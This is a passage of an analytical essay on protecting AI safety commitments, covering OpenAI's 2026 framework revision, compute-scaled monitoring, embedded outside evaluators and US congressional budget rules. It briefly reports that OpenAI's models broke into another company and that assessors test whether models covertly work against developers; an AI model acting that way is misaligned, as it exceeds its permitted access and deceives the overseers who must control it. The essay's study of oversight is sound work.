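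Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, while many other workloads stayed paused. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

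So OpenAI was still planning the revision when it first suspected that a model was already Critical, and it slowed development although the 2025 text provided for a halt. It could reply that in August it had only a suspicion, and that it was specifying the missing safeguards as it went. Still, this is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can cause a company expense and delay. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". They also came as *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, which gave it strong reasons to tighten security regardless of the framework. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would do in a year without an accident.

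OpenAI's main reason for the rewrite was that stronger models are dangerous before release as well as after it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says that most of the framework dated back to 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which partly restores the 2023 schedule. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Because a model cannot advance without a review, skipping one takes a deliberate decision. However, a model that stays in research for a long time could still become much more capable between reviews.

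OpenAI also told reporters in August that it was increasing the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason and act. It gave no amount, so nobody could later show that it had fallen short.

### Monitoring that grows with the work

OpenAI's new monitoring rule may protect safety spending better than a fixed budget would. The rule sets no budget, but it requires the company to monitor certain work, which uses compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running models to produce output) it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. According to Constantin, the company says it will not charge customers for the monitoring.

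In August the rule applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which they could use tools. For Astra, it also covered all other inference with tools. By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

If the company uses 100 units of inference compute and the rule covers half of them, monitoring adds 20% of 50, or 10 units. Monitoring is then 10 of 110 units, or about 9% of the total. In general, if the rule covers a share *c* of the original compute, monitoring makes up 0.2*c*/(1 + 0.2*c*) of the new total.

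| Original work | Covered work | Monitoring | New total | Monitoring's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 300 | 150 | 30 | 330 | 9% |

Even if the rule covered everything, a 20% overhead would make monitoring only a sixth of the total, because the total includes the overhead. If coverage stays at half, monitoring's share stays at 9% even if the company triples in size. With the same growth, the share promised in OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would have fallen to a third of its original level, because the pledge had a fixed base.

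Tying spending to an activity also changes how an executive can cut it. An executive who wants the 10 units back cannot just turn down a safety team's request, because the covered work is not supposed to run without monitoring. The executive has to stop some of that work, narrow the rule or break it. OpenAI has some record of holding up research until safeguards are ready, since in August it kept workloads paused while it moved them to environments that met its new security standards.

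The rule's weak point is its definition of covered work. If OpenAI raised the capability level at which the rule starts, or excluded some tools, it could reduce coverage from half to a quarter and save 5 of the 10 units. So far it has widened coverage and published what the rule covers, but it can narrow the rule again without anyone's approval. The 20% is also an estimate of current costs, not a minimum. If OpenAI finds a cheaper way to monitor equally well, spending should fall, and outsiders would have trouble telling that drop from one caused by worse monitoring.

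This method suits safety work that has to happen alongside another activity. It would suit basic research less well. A study of how to control much more capable systems, for example, has no natural connection to the number of hours today's models run, so any percentage would be arbitrary.

### The outside assessors

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators working inside the company the same level of access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms.

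| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion |
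| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI has previously given outsiders much less time than the roughly 500 working days Apollo's six people would have over four months if they work full time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site over three visits, or 18 working days in total if all three attended throughout. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

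OpenAI says assessors can see some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest others.

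Apollo can publish its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only after establishing it independently or after OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The right makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a restriction, but Apollo cannot use it to get the missing evidence. These terms do not seem to give any third party the power to settle a disagreement.

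OpenAI supplies the tools and compute that Apollo and Transluce need for their tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI also pays for the assessors' time or can stop an assessment halfway, though it has little need to stop one because the announced engagements are short. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but OpenAI remains free to decline. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to avoid annoying the company, even if it receives no fee. Goodfire's position is even more awkward because, according to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down.

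Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Most critics of the November agreements have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's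 public promise.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A company whose models and methods are worth stealing can reasonably restrict what outsiders take away. But security is not a reason for OpenAI to choose which employees assessors may interview. The agreements are a real improvement on six days of visits but fall well short of what Altman promised.

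For a promised budget, the more serious gap is in what the assessments cover. thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might find that a test is weak without learning that OpenAI had cut the team that ran it. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer to checking this, because it would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

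Anthropic has been slower to act on its own pledge. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* credits Anthropic with the idea of embedding evaluators but says OpenAI appeared to be the first to do it. Anthropic may eventually give assessors better terms, but it apparently had none in place as of mid-November.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies required the company's board to approve any change, after consulting the trust that can elect most of the board. The company also had to publish a change before it took effect. These rules prevent one executive from quietly revising the policy, but the board can still drop a commitment by approving the change and publishing it the same week.

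OpenAI's executives have more freedom than Anthropic's. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a designee decides. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. The board can reverse these decisions. The same person is responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework, and so decides both what resources testing gets and when a model is ready to release. The framework sets no notice period for amendments.

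Readers can compare successive versions, although the companies' own summaries of the changes may be incomplete. The list of key changes in OpenAI's 2025 version includes the decision to stop prioritizing drills but omits the removal of the doubling trigger and the monthly reports, which probably mattered more to the amount of testing.

Until recently, outsiders could do little with such a discovery except publicise it. Some laws now hold developers to parts of their published frameworks. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations. It says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those obligations. OpenAI can presumably still change those practices whenever its leadership and board agree.

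## Voting the total before the parts in the US Congress

A chief executive can rewrite a testing policy alone, but a legislature needs a majority to change a budget. Members who agree on one item may disagree on the next, so the order of votes can change the final amounts. A fixed-sequence budget procedure sets this order, usually with the total first and its division afterwards. The US Congress adopted one in 1974. Voting on the total first can make the budget smaller or larger, and it does little to protect any single item within the total.

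### The sequence since 1974

Before 1974 Congress had no procedure for considering the federal budget as a whole. It passed separate tax and spending laws, and the budget was whatever they added up to. According to *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024), this left the president's proposal as the only plan for the whole budget. President Nixon was also refusing to spend money that Congress had approved for programmes he opposed. The 1974 act responded to both problems. It is a framework law, which sets the procedure for a class of later decisions without making them. It did not set the budget's size or require it to balance.

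The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Resolution and Spending Legislation* (2009) describes the modern sequence:

1. The president sends Congress a budget request in early February, and the committees of each chamber tell its budget committee what they want.
2. By April 15, the two chambers are supposed to adopt a budget resolution. It sets total spending, revenue and debt for the coming year and the four after it, and divides the spending among 20 broad categories such as national defence.
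3. The budget committees convert these categories into a sum for each committee. The appropriations committees, which handle the spending that Congress approves every year, divide their sum among 12 subcommittees.
4. Each subcommittee writes one spending bill, which may not exceed its share. The fiscal year starts on October 1.

The order was originally less strict. As Joyce explains, the April resolution set only targets. Committees then wrote their bills, and a second resolution in September could instruct them to change any laws that did not fit, a step called reconciliation. The firm total therefore came after the parts, about two weeks before the fiscal year began, which left little time to change anything. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his budget director, David Stockman, got reconciliation moved to the April resolution, and Congress later dropped the second resolution.

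### Why the order can change the total

The IMF's *Top-Down Budgeting* (2009) compares the choice to a dinner with friends, who can either agree on the bill in advance or choose the starter, main course and dessert one by one. Whether the first method is cheaper depends on what the friends want.

In *The budget process and the size of the budget*, Ferejohn and Krehbiel (1987) compared legislatures that fix the total budget and then divide it with legislatures that vote on each item and add up the results. They found that fixing the total first sometimes produces the larger budget.

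In a simple example, three legislators, Adams, Brown and Clark, have to fund AI safety and other work. Adams wants 10 units for safety and none for other work, written (10,0). Brown wants (0,10) and Clark wants (4,4). Each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal, measured as the straight-line distance on a graph with safety on one axis and other work on the other.

If the three vote item by item, the middle preference wins each time. On safety, Adams wants 10, Brown wants 0 and Clark wants 4. Brown and Clark will vote down anything above 4, while Adams and Clark will vote down anything below it. The same happens with other work, so the budget is 4 for safety and 4 for other work, a total of 8.

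If the legislators vote on the total first, they have to anticipate how they will divide it. Adams wants safety to get 10 more than other work, Brown wants it to get 10 less, and Clark wants the two to be equal. Clark is in the middle, so they will split any total evenly. Each legislator therefore chooses a total by comparing even splits. Adams prefers (5,5), because beyond that point the harm from more spending on other work outweighs the benefit of more safety money. Brown also prefers (5,5), for the same reason with safety and other work reversed, and Clark prefers (4,4). Two of the three want a total of 10, so the budget is (5,5).

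Now suppose Adams and Brown want smaller budgets, (6,0) and (0,6), and Clark wants (5,5). Clark is still in the middle on each item, so voting item by item gives (5,5). But Clark now wants the largest total, while Adams and Brown both want a total of 6. If the vote on the total comes first, they can impose 6, which gives (3,3).

| Ideals of Adams, Brown and Clark | Item by item | Total first |
|---|---|---|
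| (10,0), (0,10), (4,4) | (4,4), total 8 | (5,5), total 10 |
| (6,0), (0,6), (5,5) | (5,5), total 10 | (3,3), total 6 |

With these preferences, voting item by item produces a total equal to the median amount for safety plus the median amount for other work. Voting on the total first produces the median of the totals that the legislators want, which can be larger or smaller. The two orders sometimes produce the same result, for example when the legislators' ideals are (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6), because the same legislator is in the middle of every vote.

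Switching to a vote on the total first raises safety spending from 4 to 5 in the first example and cuts it from 5 to 3 in the second. Someone who wanted more money for safety would need to know the other members' preferences before deciding which order to support.

### Reopening the result

Suppose the legislators in the first example vote on the total first and reach (5,5), and somebody then proposes changing one item at a time. The table shows how far each budget is from each legislator's ideal, so a smaller number is better.

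| Budget | Adams | Brown | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5), the total-first result | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| (4,5), after a cut to safety | 7.81 | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| (4,4), after a cut to other work | 7.21 | 7.21 | 0 |

Brown and Clark both gain from cutting safety to 4, so that proposal passes. Adams and Clark then both gain from cutting other work to 4, which puts the budget back at (4,4), where voting item by item would have put it. Adams and Brown end up slightly worse off than at (5,5), and would have rejected (4,4) in a single vote between the two budgets. Foreseeing this does not help them, because Brown knows that Adams and Clark will cut other work whatever happens to safety, and so still does better by cutting safety.

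In the second example, reopening the items instead raises the budget from (3,3) to (5,5). If members could also reopen the total, Adams and Brown would vote to restore the earlier total, and a majority could then change the items again. Voting on the total first is therefore binding only while some other rule stops members from reopening the result. A legislature that votes on the total in April but lets any majority revisit the items in June is in effect voting item by item.

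*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) gives some reason for optimism. In its model, one member makes all the proposals and can keep replacing an approved policy until there is nothing more to gain. In some equilibria, the other members protect each other's benefits, because each would have a weaker bargaining position later if another lost out. Adams and Brown might similarly refuse to cut each other's items if they expected to face the same choice every year. The budget would then depend on their informal alliance, which could break up after an election.

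### A fixed total does not protect any line

Even if nobody can reopen the total, the amount for each item can still change. Suppose that in the first example Clark loses interest in safety and now wants (2,6). Adams and Brown still want a total of 10, so the total does not change. But Clark, who is still in the middle on how to divide it, now wants other work to get 4 more than safety, so the budget moves from (5,5) to (3,7). Safety loses two fifths of its money even though the legislature has kept to its total.

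Congress leaves at least as much room for this. The budget resolution contains no amounts for specific agencies or programmes. Committees often explain their assumptions in an accompanying report. The report on the 2009 resolution included an assumption of about $2 billion for the Energy Department's work on energy efficiency and renewable energy, $738 million more than the president had requested. Such assumptions do not bind the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. These committees could therefore ignore a future assumption of $100 million for testing AI systems. They can also redivide their money among the 12 subcommittees at any time, as long as they report the new figures.

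The limit on each bill is also a ceiling, whereas a safety programme needs a floor, a minimum below which its allocation may not fall. Subcommittees usually spend right up to their limit, so a member who wants to add money for a programme during debate in the full chamber, including one the subcommittee left out, generally has to cut something else first or in the same amendment. A member who wants to cut or remove a programme doesn't have to make any other change, because a cut cannot push the bill over its limit.

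Reconciliation works the same way for direct spending, the programmes whose costs follow from permanent laws about who qualifies and what they receive. The 2006 resolution instructed the House Agriculture Committee to reduce spending on its programmes by $173 million in the first year and $3 billion over five years. The House Budget Committee explained that such a directive specifies only the change in spending, and the committee in charge of the programmes decides how to achieve it. *On the Origins of Budget Reconciliation* (Coppess, 2025) describes a much larger case, in which Congress was advancing a reconciliation process that might require cutting at least $230 billion from the Farm Bill, a figure that did not specify which programmes would shrink.

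A company that sets its total computing capacity before dividing it is in much the same position. Anthropic, for example, plans its compute as a single pool, so its safety researchers could not infer their share even from a firm commitment to the pool's size.

One way to avoid this is to make support for the total conditional on how it is divided. Adams, for example, could offer to support a total of 10 only if 5 went to safety. In *Sequential and Simultaneous Budgeting Under Different Voting Rules*, Boranbay (2008) found that budgets depend heavily on procedure when members cannot attach such explicit conditions to their proposals, but that the order of decisions stops mattering when they can. But such a condition protects the safety money only if it still holds when the legislature divides the total, which again requires a bar on reopening.

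### How House members chose their procedure

If the order of voting affects the result, members should want to choose the order. In both examples, Adams and Brown do better when members vote on the total first, so they would vote for that procedure both times, even though it leads to a larger budget in one example and a smaller budget in the other.

Ferejohn and Krehbiel looked for this behaviour in the House of Representatives between 1980 and 1983. Members could then choose how strictly to apply the new budget process, usually by adopting a rule, a resolution that sets how the House will debate and vote on a particular bill. The theory predicts that members will compare the results they expect under each procedure and choose the procedure whose result they like best. The evidence generally supported this. An earlier version of the paper, *Reconciliation and the Size of the Budget*, described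 the choice as one about how strictly to use reconciliation.

The best-known use of reconciliation in those years fits the theory. In 1981 Reagan's supporters in Congress used it to pass his budget cuts as a package, over the objections of the committees that ran the programmes. They would probably have been less enthusiastic about the procedure if it had protected those programmes. Four years in one chamber is a small sample, and members were still learning the process, but Congress's later use of reconciliation also fits the theory. Joyce reports that majorities used it to reduce projected deficits in the 1980s and 1990s, and that since the late 1990s they have been more likely to use it for tax cuts and spending increases that add to deficits. It has been especially attractive in the Senate, where it lets a majority pass a bill without the larger majority needed to end a filibuster.

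If members choose rules according to the results they expect, any procedure is a weaker way to commit to a budget, because it will probably last only while a majority likes those results. A majority that has turned against safety spending can first change the procedure that protected it.

### Whether the order or the leader matters

Hallerberg and von Hagen (1997), in *Sequencing and the Size of the Budget*, objected that Ferejohn and Krehbiel had left out the problems that voting on the total first was supposed to solve. Some politicians want a large budget for its own sake. Others do not consider the full cost of the programmes they support, which leads to the common pool problem.

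Hallerberg (1996), in *The Common Pool Problem in European Parliaments*, traces the problem to legislators who win votes by bringing public works to their districts, while each district pays only a small part of the national taxes that fund them. Suppose ten districts share all taxes equally, and each could have a project that costs 100 and is worth 30 to its residents. Each district pays only 10 towards its own project, so each representative asks for one. If all ten succeed, every district pays 100 in tax and gets a project worth 30.

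When Hallerberg and von Hagen added legislators who count only part of a programme's cost to a similar model, voting on the total first did not by itself make the budget smaller. This makes sense if legislators undercount costs in both votes, since someone who counts only a tenth of the cost will want too much spending whether the vote is on one programme or the total. It helped to have an agenda setter, a person or body that decides which budget the others vote on, who could make legislators face the full tax bill. They also found that voting item by item produces the smaller budget when legislators mainly want to increase the spending that matters to their own constituents and their ideal budgets are close together.

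They concluded that supporters of total-first budgeting may be crediting the order of voting with what centralized control achieved, and they reinterpreted the history of US budgeting since the Second World War accordingly. The effects of the two are hard to separate. In 1981, moving reconciliation to the spring put a firm total first, but it also shifted power from many committees to the people who assembled the package.

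This argument makes voting on the total first look even less useful for protecting safety money. An agenda setter who considers the full cost of every project will probably stop some wasteful ones, but may also count safety research as wasteful. OpenAI's senior managers had this sort of central control when they reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

### Testing the theory in a laboratory

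The effect of voting order is hard to isolate from historical evidence, because members of Congress choose their own procedures and nobody can observe exactly what they want. *Budget Processes* (Ehrhart, Gardner and colleagues, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) therefore tested the theory on people voting in a laboratory. Jürgen von Hagen, who had co-written the reply to Ferejohn and Krehbiel, was one of the four economists involved.

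An earlier version of *Budget Processes* reports 128 voting experiments. It also gives a condition under which the two voting orders should produce the same budget, and shows that when the budgets differ, voting on the total first does not always produce the smaller one. The theory explained both the groups' final budgets and individual participants' votes well.

This is good evidence that people can work out how to vote in these procedures, which is quite hard because anyone voting on the total has to predict how the group will divide it. But the experiment cannot show that Congress would follow its own voting order, because laboratory participants cannot skip the vote on the total or call a new vote the following week.

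### Skipping the total

Congress sets total spending in a budget resolution before it votes on the parts. The resolution is not a law, and the president does not sign it. It binds only Congress, through procedural objections that members can often waive. It may let the chairs of the budget committees raise a committee's allocation later if a bill on a specified subject comes up. Sometimes savings elsewhere must offset the bill's cost.

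Congress can also fail to adopt a resolution. Brookings (2017) counted ten such failures since 1974, nine of them since 2001, including every year from 2010 to 2014. The resolution had also become partisan by then, and no member of the minority party had voted for the majority's version since 2008. Joyce adds that in recent years congressional leaders have tended to settle the total for annual spending among themselves, without the budget committees. The total still comes before the parts, but it depends on a political deal.

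Congress is also late with its annual spending bills, which has more serious consequences. Joyce found that Congress had finished all of them on time in only 3 of 48 fiscal years. Since 1981, agencies that depend on these bills have generally had to shut down when their money runs out, and by 2024 this had happened ten times. To avoid shutdowns, Congress passes temporary funding measures, an average of five a year between 1998 and 2023, until it agrees on the final bills. By contrast, no agency closes when Congress fails to adopt a budget resolution. That failure is public, but nobody outside Congress can make it adopt one, and members face few consequences for going without.

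## US spending caps and automatic cuts since 1985

Since 1985 Congress has repeatedly tried to enforce its budget limits by passing laws that order automatic spending cuts if it exceeds them. A few of these cuts took effect, most notably in 2013, when the two parties could not agree on how to avoid them. When both chambers and the president wanted to avoid the cuts, they did, often without repealing the law that required them.

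### Why Congress passes framework laws

A framework law only sets the procedure for later decisions, so Congress could get the same results by voting differently when each decision comes up. Garrett (2008), in *Framework Legislation and Federalism*, gives five reasons why legislators pass one anyway:

- They want to show voters that they are dealing with a problem.
- They want neutral rules for a group of decisions before they know who will gain from each.
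- They need information that no single member has much reason to gather. A member who spends months estimating a bill's cost does all the work, while every other member shares the benefit.
- They want to make certain results harder to reach in future, even for themselves.
- They want to take power from committees they no longer trust.

Garrett's main example is the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which makes it harder for Congress to give states and cities costly duties without the money to carry them out. House Republicans had promised it in the 1994 campaign that won them a majority. Under the act, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan forecaster, estimates what a bill would cost states and cities. Members can object if the unfunded cost exceeds a threshold, originally $50 million a year.

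Legislators must pass such a law before they know which of their favourite bills it will obstruct, or they will exempt those bills. The laboratory in the first section likewise preferred a 20% safety share only before its rival's release. But acting early also requires legislators to define which bills the law will cover before they have seen them. The 1995 act generally does not cover conditions of federal grants, so it did not apply to a 2001 education law that placed heavy demands on states and school districts. An AI safety rule would probably have similar gaps, since its drafters would have to define safety research years before anyone did it.

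Most of these laws also give each chamber a way out by explicitly reserving its right to change its own procedures without the consent of the other chamber or the president (Garrett 2006, *Conditions for Framework Legislation*).

### Objections and waivers

Congress enforces its budget rules mainly through *points of order*, objections that a bill or amendment breaks a rule. The chair rules on the objection, and if it succeeds, the chamber cannot vote on the proposal. According to the House Rules Committee's guide *Budget Act Points of Order Applicable*, these rules are enforced only if a member objects.

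In the House, a majority can waive objections to a bill in advance through the special rule it adopts for debating the bill. A majority that wants the bill can therefore usually set aside the budget rule without a separate vote. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 prevents this for unfunded mandates by letting any member who objects force a separate vote. A majority can still override the objection, but its members have to go on record.

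Waiving most budget objections in the Senate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can hold the majority to a rule. One such rule, the *Byrd rule*, keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills, which need only a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts 69 motions to waive the rule between 1985 and 2022, of which senators rejected 60.

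A large enough bipartisan group can still meet the threshold for waiving a budget rule. Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Waives Its Deficit Rule for the Permitting Bill* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Senator Jeff Merkley objected that a bill would add hundreds of millions of dollars to the deficit, and the Senate waived its offset rule 70 to 26. A new majority can also lower the threshold. In 2005 a Republican Senate began requiring 60 votes to waive objections to unfunded mandates, and senators soon used the requirement to defeat two amendments that would have raised the minimum wage. After Democrats won control, they restored the simple-majority threshold.

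Counting votes understates the effect of these rules, because staff often rewrite a bill to avoid an objection. When CBO estimated that a bill to stop states from taxing internet access would exceed the 1995 act's threshold, Congress narrowed the bill. Garrett reports that in the act's first ten years, 700 bills contained mandates, but only 64 exceeded the threshold. Drafters may have written some of the other 636 to stay below it.

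Courts do not generally enforce these procedures, so members of Congress must enforce rules meant to restrain them. Garrett doubts that courts should step in, because Congress would then pass fewer framework laws and judges would struggle to tell whether members had complied.

### Deficit targets, 1985 to 1990

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on each year's deficit and lowered that limit to zero by 1991. If forecasts at the start of a fiscal year showed a deficit too far above the limit, the law ordered a *sequester*, an across-the-board cut to every programme it did not exempt. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

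| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | | 0 | 255 |

A first sequester of about $12 billion took effect in early 1986. That July, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the act's provision giving the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, the final say on the size of the cuts. The Court held that deciding the cuts was executive work, which Congress could not give to an officer it could remove. Under the act's fallback procedure, Congress then had to vote for each round of cuts, so they were no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress gave the final say to the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It also raised the deficit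 targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

The act tested only the forecast at the start of each year. Optimistic forecasts could satisfy it, and a deficit that grew afterwards triggered no cuts. Congress also moved payments between years. In 1989 it moved a military payday from October to September, which shifted the cost from the fiscal year about to be tested to one that had already been tested.

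By 1990 the economy was weakening, and the forecast deficit was so far above the target that the act would have required cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress and President George H. W. Bush dropped the targets instead. In the first section's example, a penalty had to exceed what the laboratory gained by cutting safety. The automatic cuts were easily large enough as a penalty, but the people who faced them could cancel them, and the size of the cuts gave both parties a reason to do so.

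### The caps of 1990

The replacement held Congress responsible for its own votes and not for changes in the economy. As the congressional guide *The Basic Framework* describes, the 1990 law capped the spending that Congress approves each year. It also created the pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rule, which required Congress to offset new tax cuts and direct spending with tax increases or spending cuts elsewhere. Breaking either limit would trigger a sequester in that category of spending.

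The caps seem to have worked for most of the 1990s. Spending under them rose only from $533 billion in 1991 to $552 billion in 1998, so it fell after inflation. But the end of the Cold War had made it easier to cut the military budget, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the law.

In 1998 the government ran its first surplus since 1969, and members of Congress lost their main reason for accepting the limits. If the president agreed, they could exempt spending from the caps by calling it an emergency, and they did this for about $4.5 billion of the 2000 census, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. Congress then raised the cap for 2001 from about $540 billion to $637 billion. It also erased the costs recorded under the offset rule, so the large tax cut of 2001 did not trigger a sequester. By 2002, when both limits expired, annual spending had reached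 $734 billion, a third more than in 1998.

### The caps of 2011

In 2011 a Republican House and a Democratic president agreed on ten years of new spending caps. They also created a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.2 trillion of further savings. If it failed, automatic cuts would make up the savings, half of them from defence, so that both parties would have something to lose. The committee failed anyway, and the first round of cuts, about $85 billion, took effect in March 2013 after Congress had delayed and reduced it.

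These cuts happened because each party preferred them to the other's alternative. Republicans would not accept tax increases, Democrats would not accept deeper cuts to social programmes, and neither could repeal the law alone. Once both parties wanted to spend more on defence and domestic programmes, they raised the caps for every remaining year.

| Act | Years covered | Increase in the caps over both years |
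|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | about $63 billion |
| 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | about $80 billion |
| 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | about $296 billion |
| 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | about $320 billion |

The table shows each increase relative to the caps after the automatic cuts had lowered them. The first two acts reversed part of those cuts, while the 2018 act raised the caps above the levels originally set in 2011. Congress also relabelled some ordinary military spending as war funding, which the caps did not cover.

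The 2011 law also orders a yearly cut to some direct spending, including Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. This part of the law is still in force, and OMB calculated another round of cuts for 2026. Congress has extended the cuts several times, partly because the projected savings help to offset the cost of other bills on paper. They have probably lasted longer than the caps because they are small and familiar, and because cancelling them would increase projected deficits.

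### Clearing the ledger

Congress revived the offset rule as a statute in 2010. OMB keeps a ledger of how much each year's new laws add to the deficit through taxes and direct spending. If the session ends with the ledger showing a net increase in the deficit for the coming year, OMB must order cuts to Medicare and certain other programmes.

No such debt has ever led to a cut. *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, lists the ways Congress has avoided these cuts. The table gives some of its examples.

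| Law | Ten-year cost | How Congress avoided the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare payments to doctors, 2015 | $142 billion | Kept the cost off the ledger in the same bill |
| Tax cuts, 2017 | $1,482 billion | Removed the cost in a later law |
| Pandemic relief, 2021 | $2,033 billion | Postponed the debt, then cleared it |
| Tax and spending act, 2025 | $3,383 billion | Cleared the debt in a later law |

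Congress repeatedly postponed the pandemic relief debt. It moved the debt for 2022 to 2023, then moved the debts for 2023 and 2024 to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. By late 2024, $1.7 trillion was due in 2025 alone, according to CRFB's *Addressing the Statutory PAYGO Scorecard*. That December, Congress set all the balances to zero.

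Large costs were back on the ledger within a year, mostly because of the tax and spending act of July 2025. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) put the cost of that year's laws at $2,646 billion over five years and $4,440 billion over ten. The ledger spreads each total evenly, which gives $529 billion and $444 billion a year respectively. OMB could not have cut $529 billion, because the law exempts many programmes and limits the Medicare cut to 4%. CRFB's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimated that the actual cut would have been up to $200 billion.

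Congress avoided the automatic cuts with one sentence in the November 2025 act that ended a government shutdown, which ordered that the balances "shall be zero". OMB's report shows both the balances and their cancellation, so the failure to make the cuts was public. But a member who objected to canceling the balances would have had to vote against reopening the government. Representative Thomas Massie proposed removing the sentence, and CRFB noted that the House had not scheduled a vote on his amendment. A separate vote, like the one the 1995 act guarantees for unfunded mandates, would at least have made members defend the waiver.

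CRFB believes that the offset law has kept many bills that would add to the deficit from coming up for debate. Gleckman argues in *It Is Time To Repeal Congress’s Budget Rules And Start Over* that the budget process as a whole has probably made deficits much worse, because reconciliation let majorities pass large tax cuts and spending bills without 60 Senate votes. Both claims depend on what Congress would have done under other rules, which nobody can observe. Both could also be true, if the offset law stops small bills that few members would fight for but Congress waives it for large ones.

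### Changing the baseline

The 2025 act also had to get through the Senate as a reconciliation bill. The Byrd rule bars such a bill from adding to deficits after the period it covers, here after 2034. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. But a bill's cost is measured against a *baseline*, the forecast of spending and revenue without the bill, and Republicans found a way to change the baseline with a simple majority.

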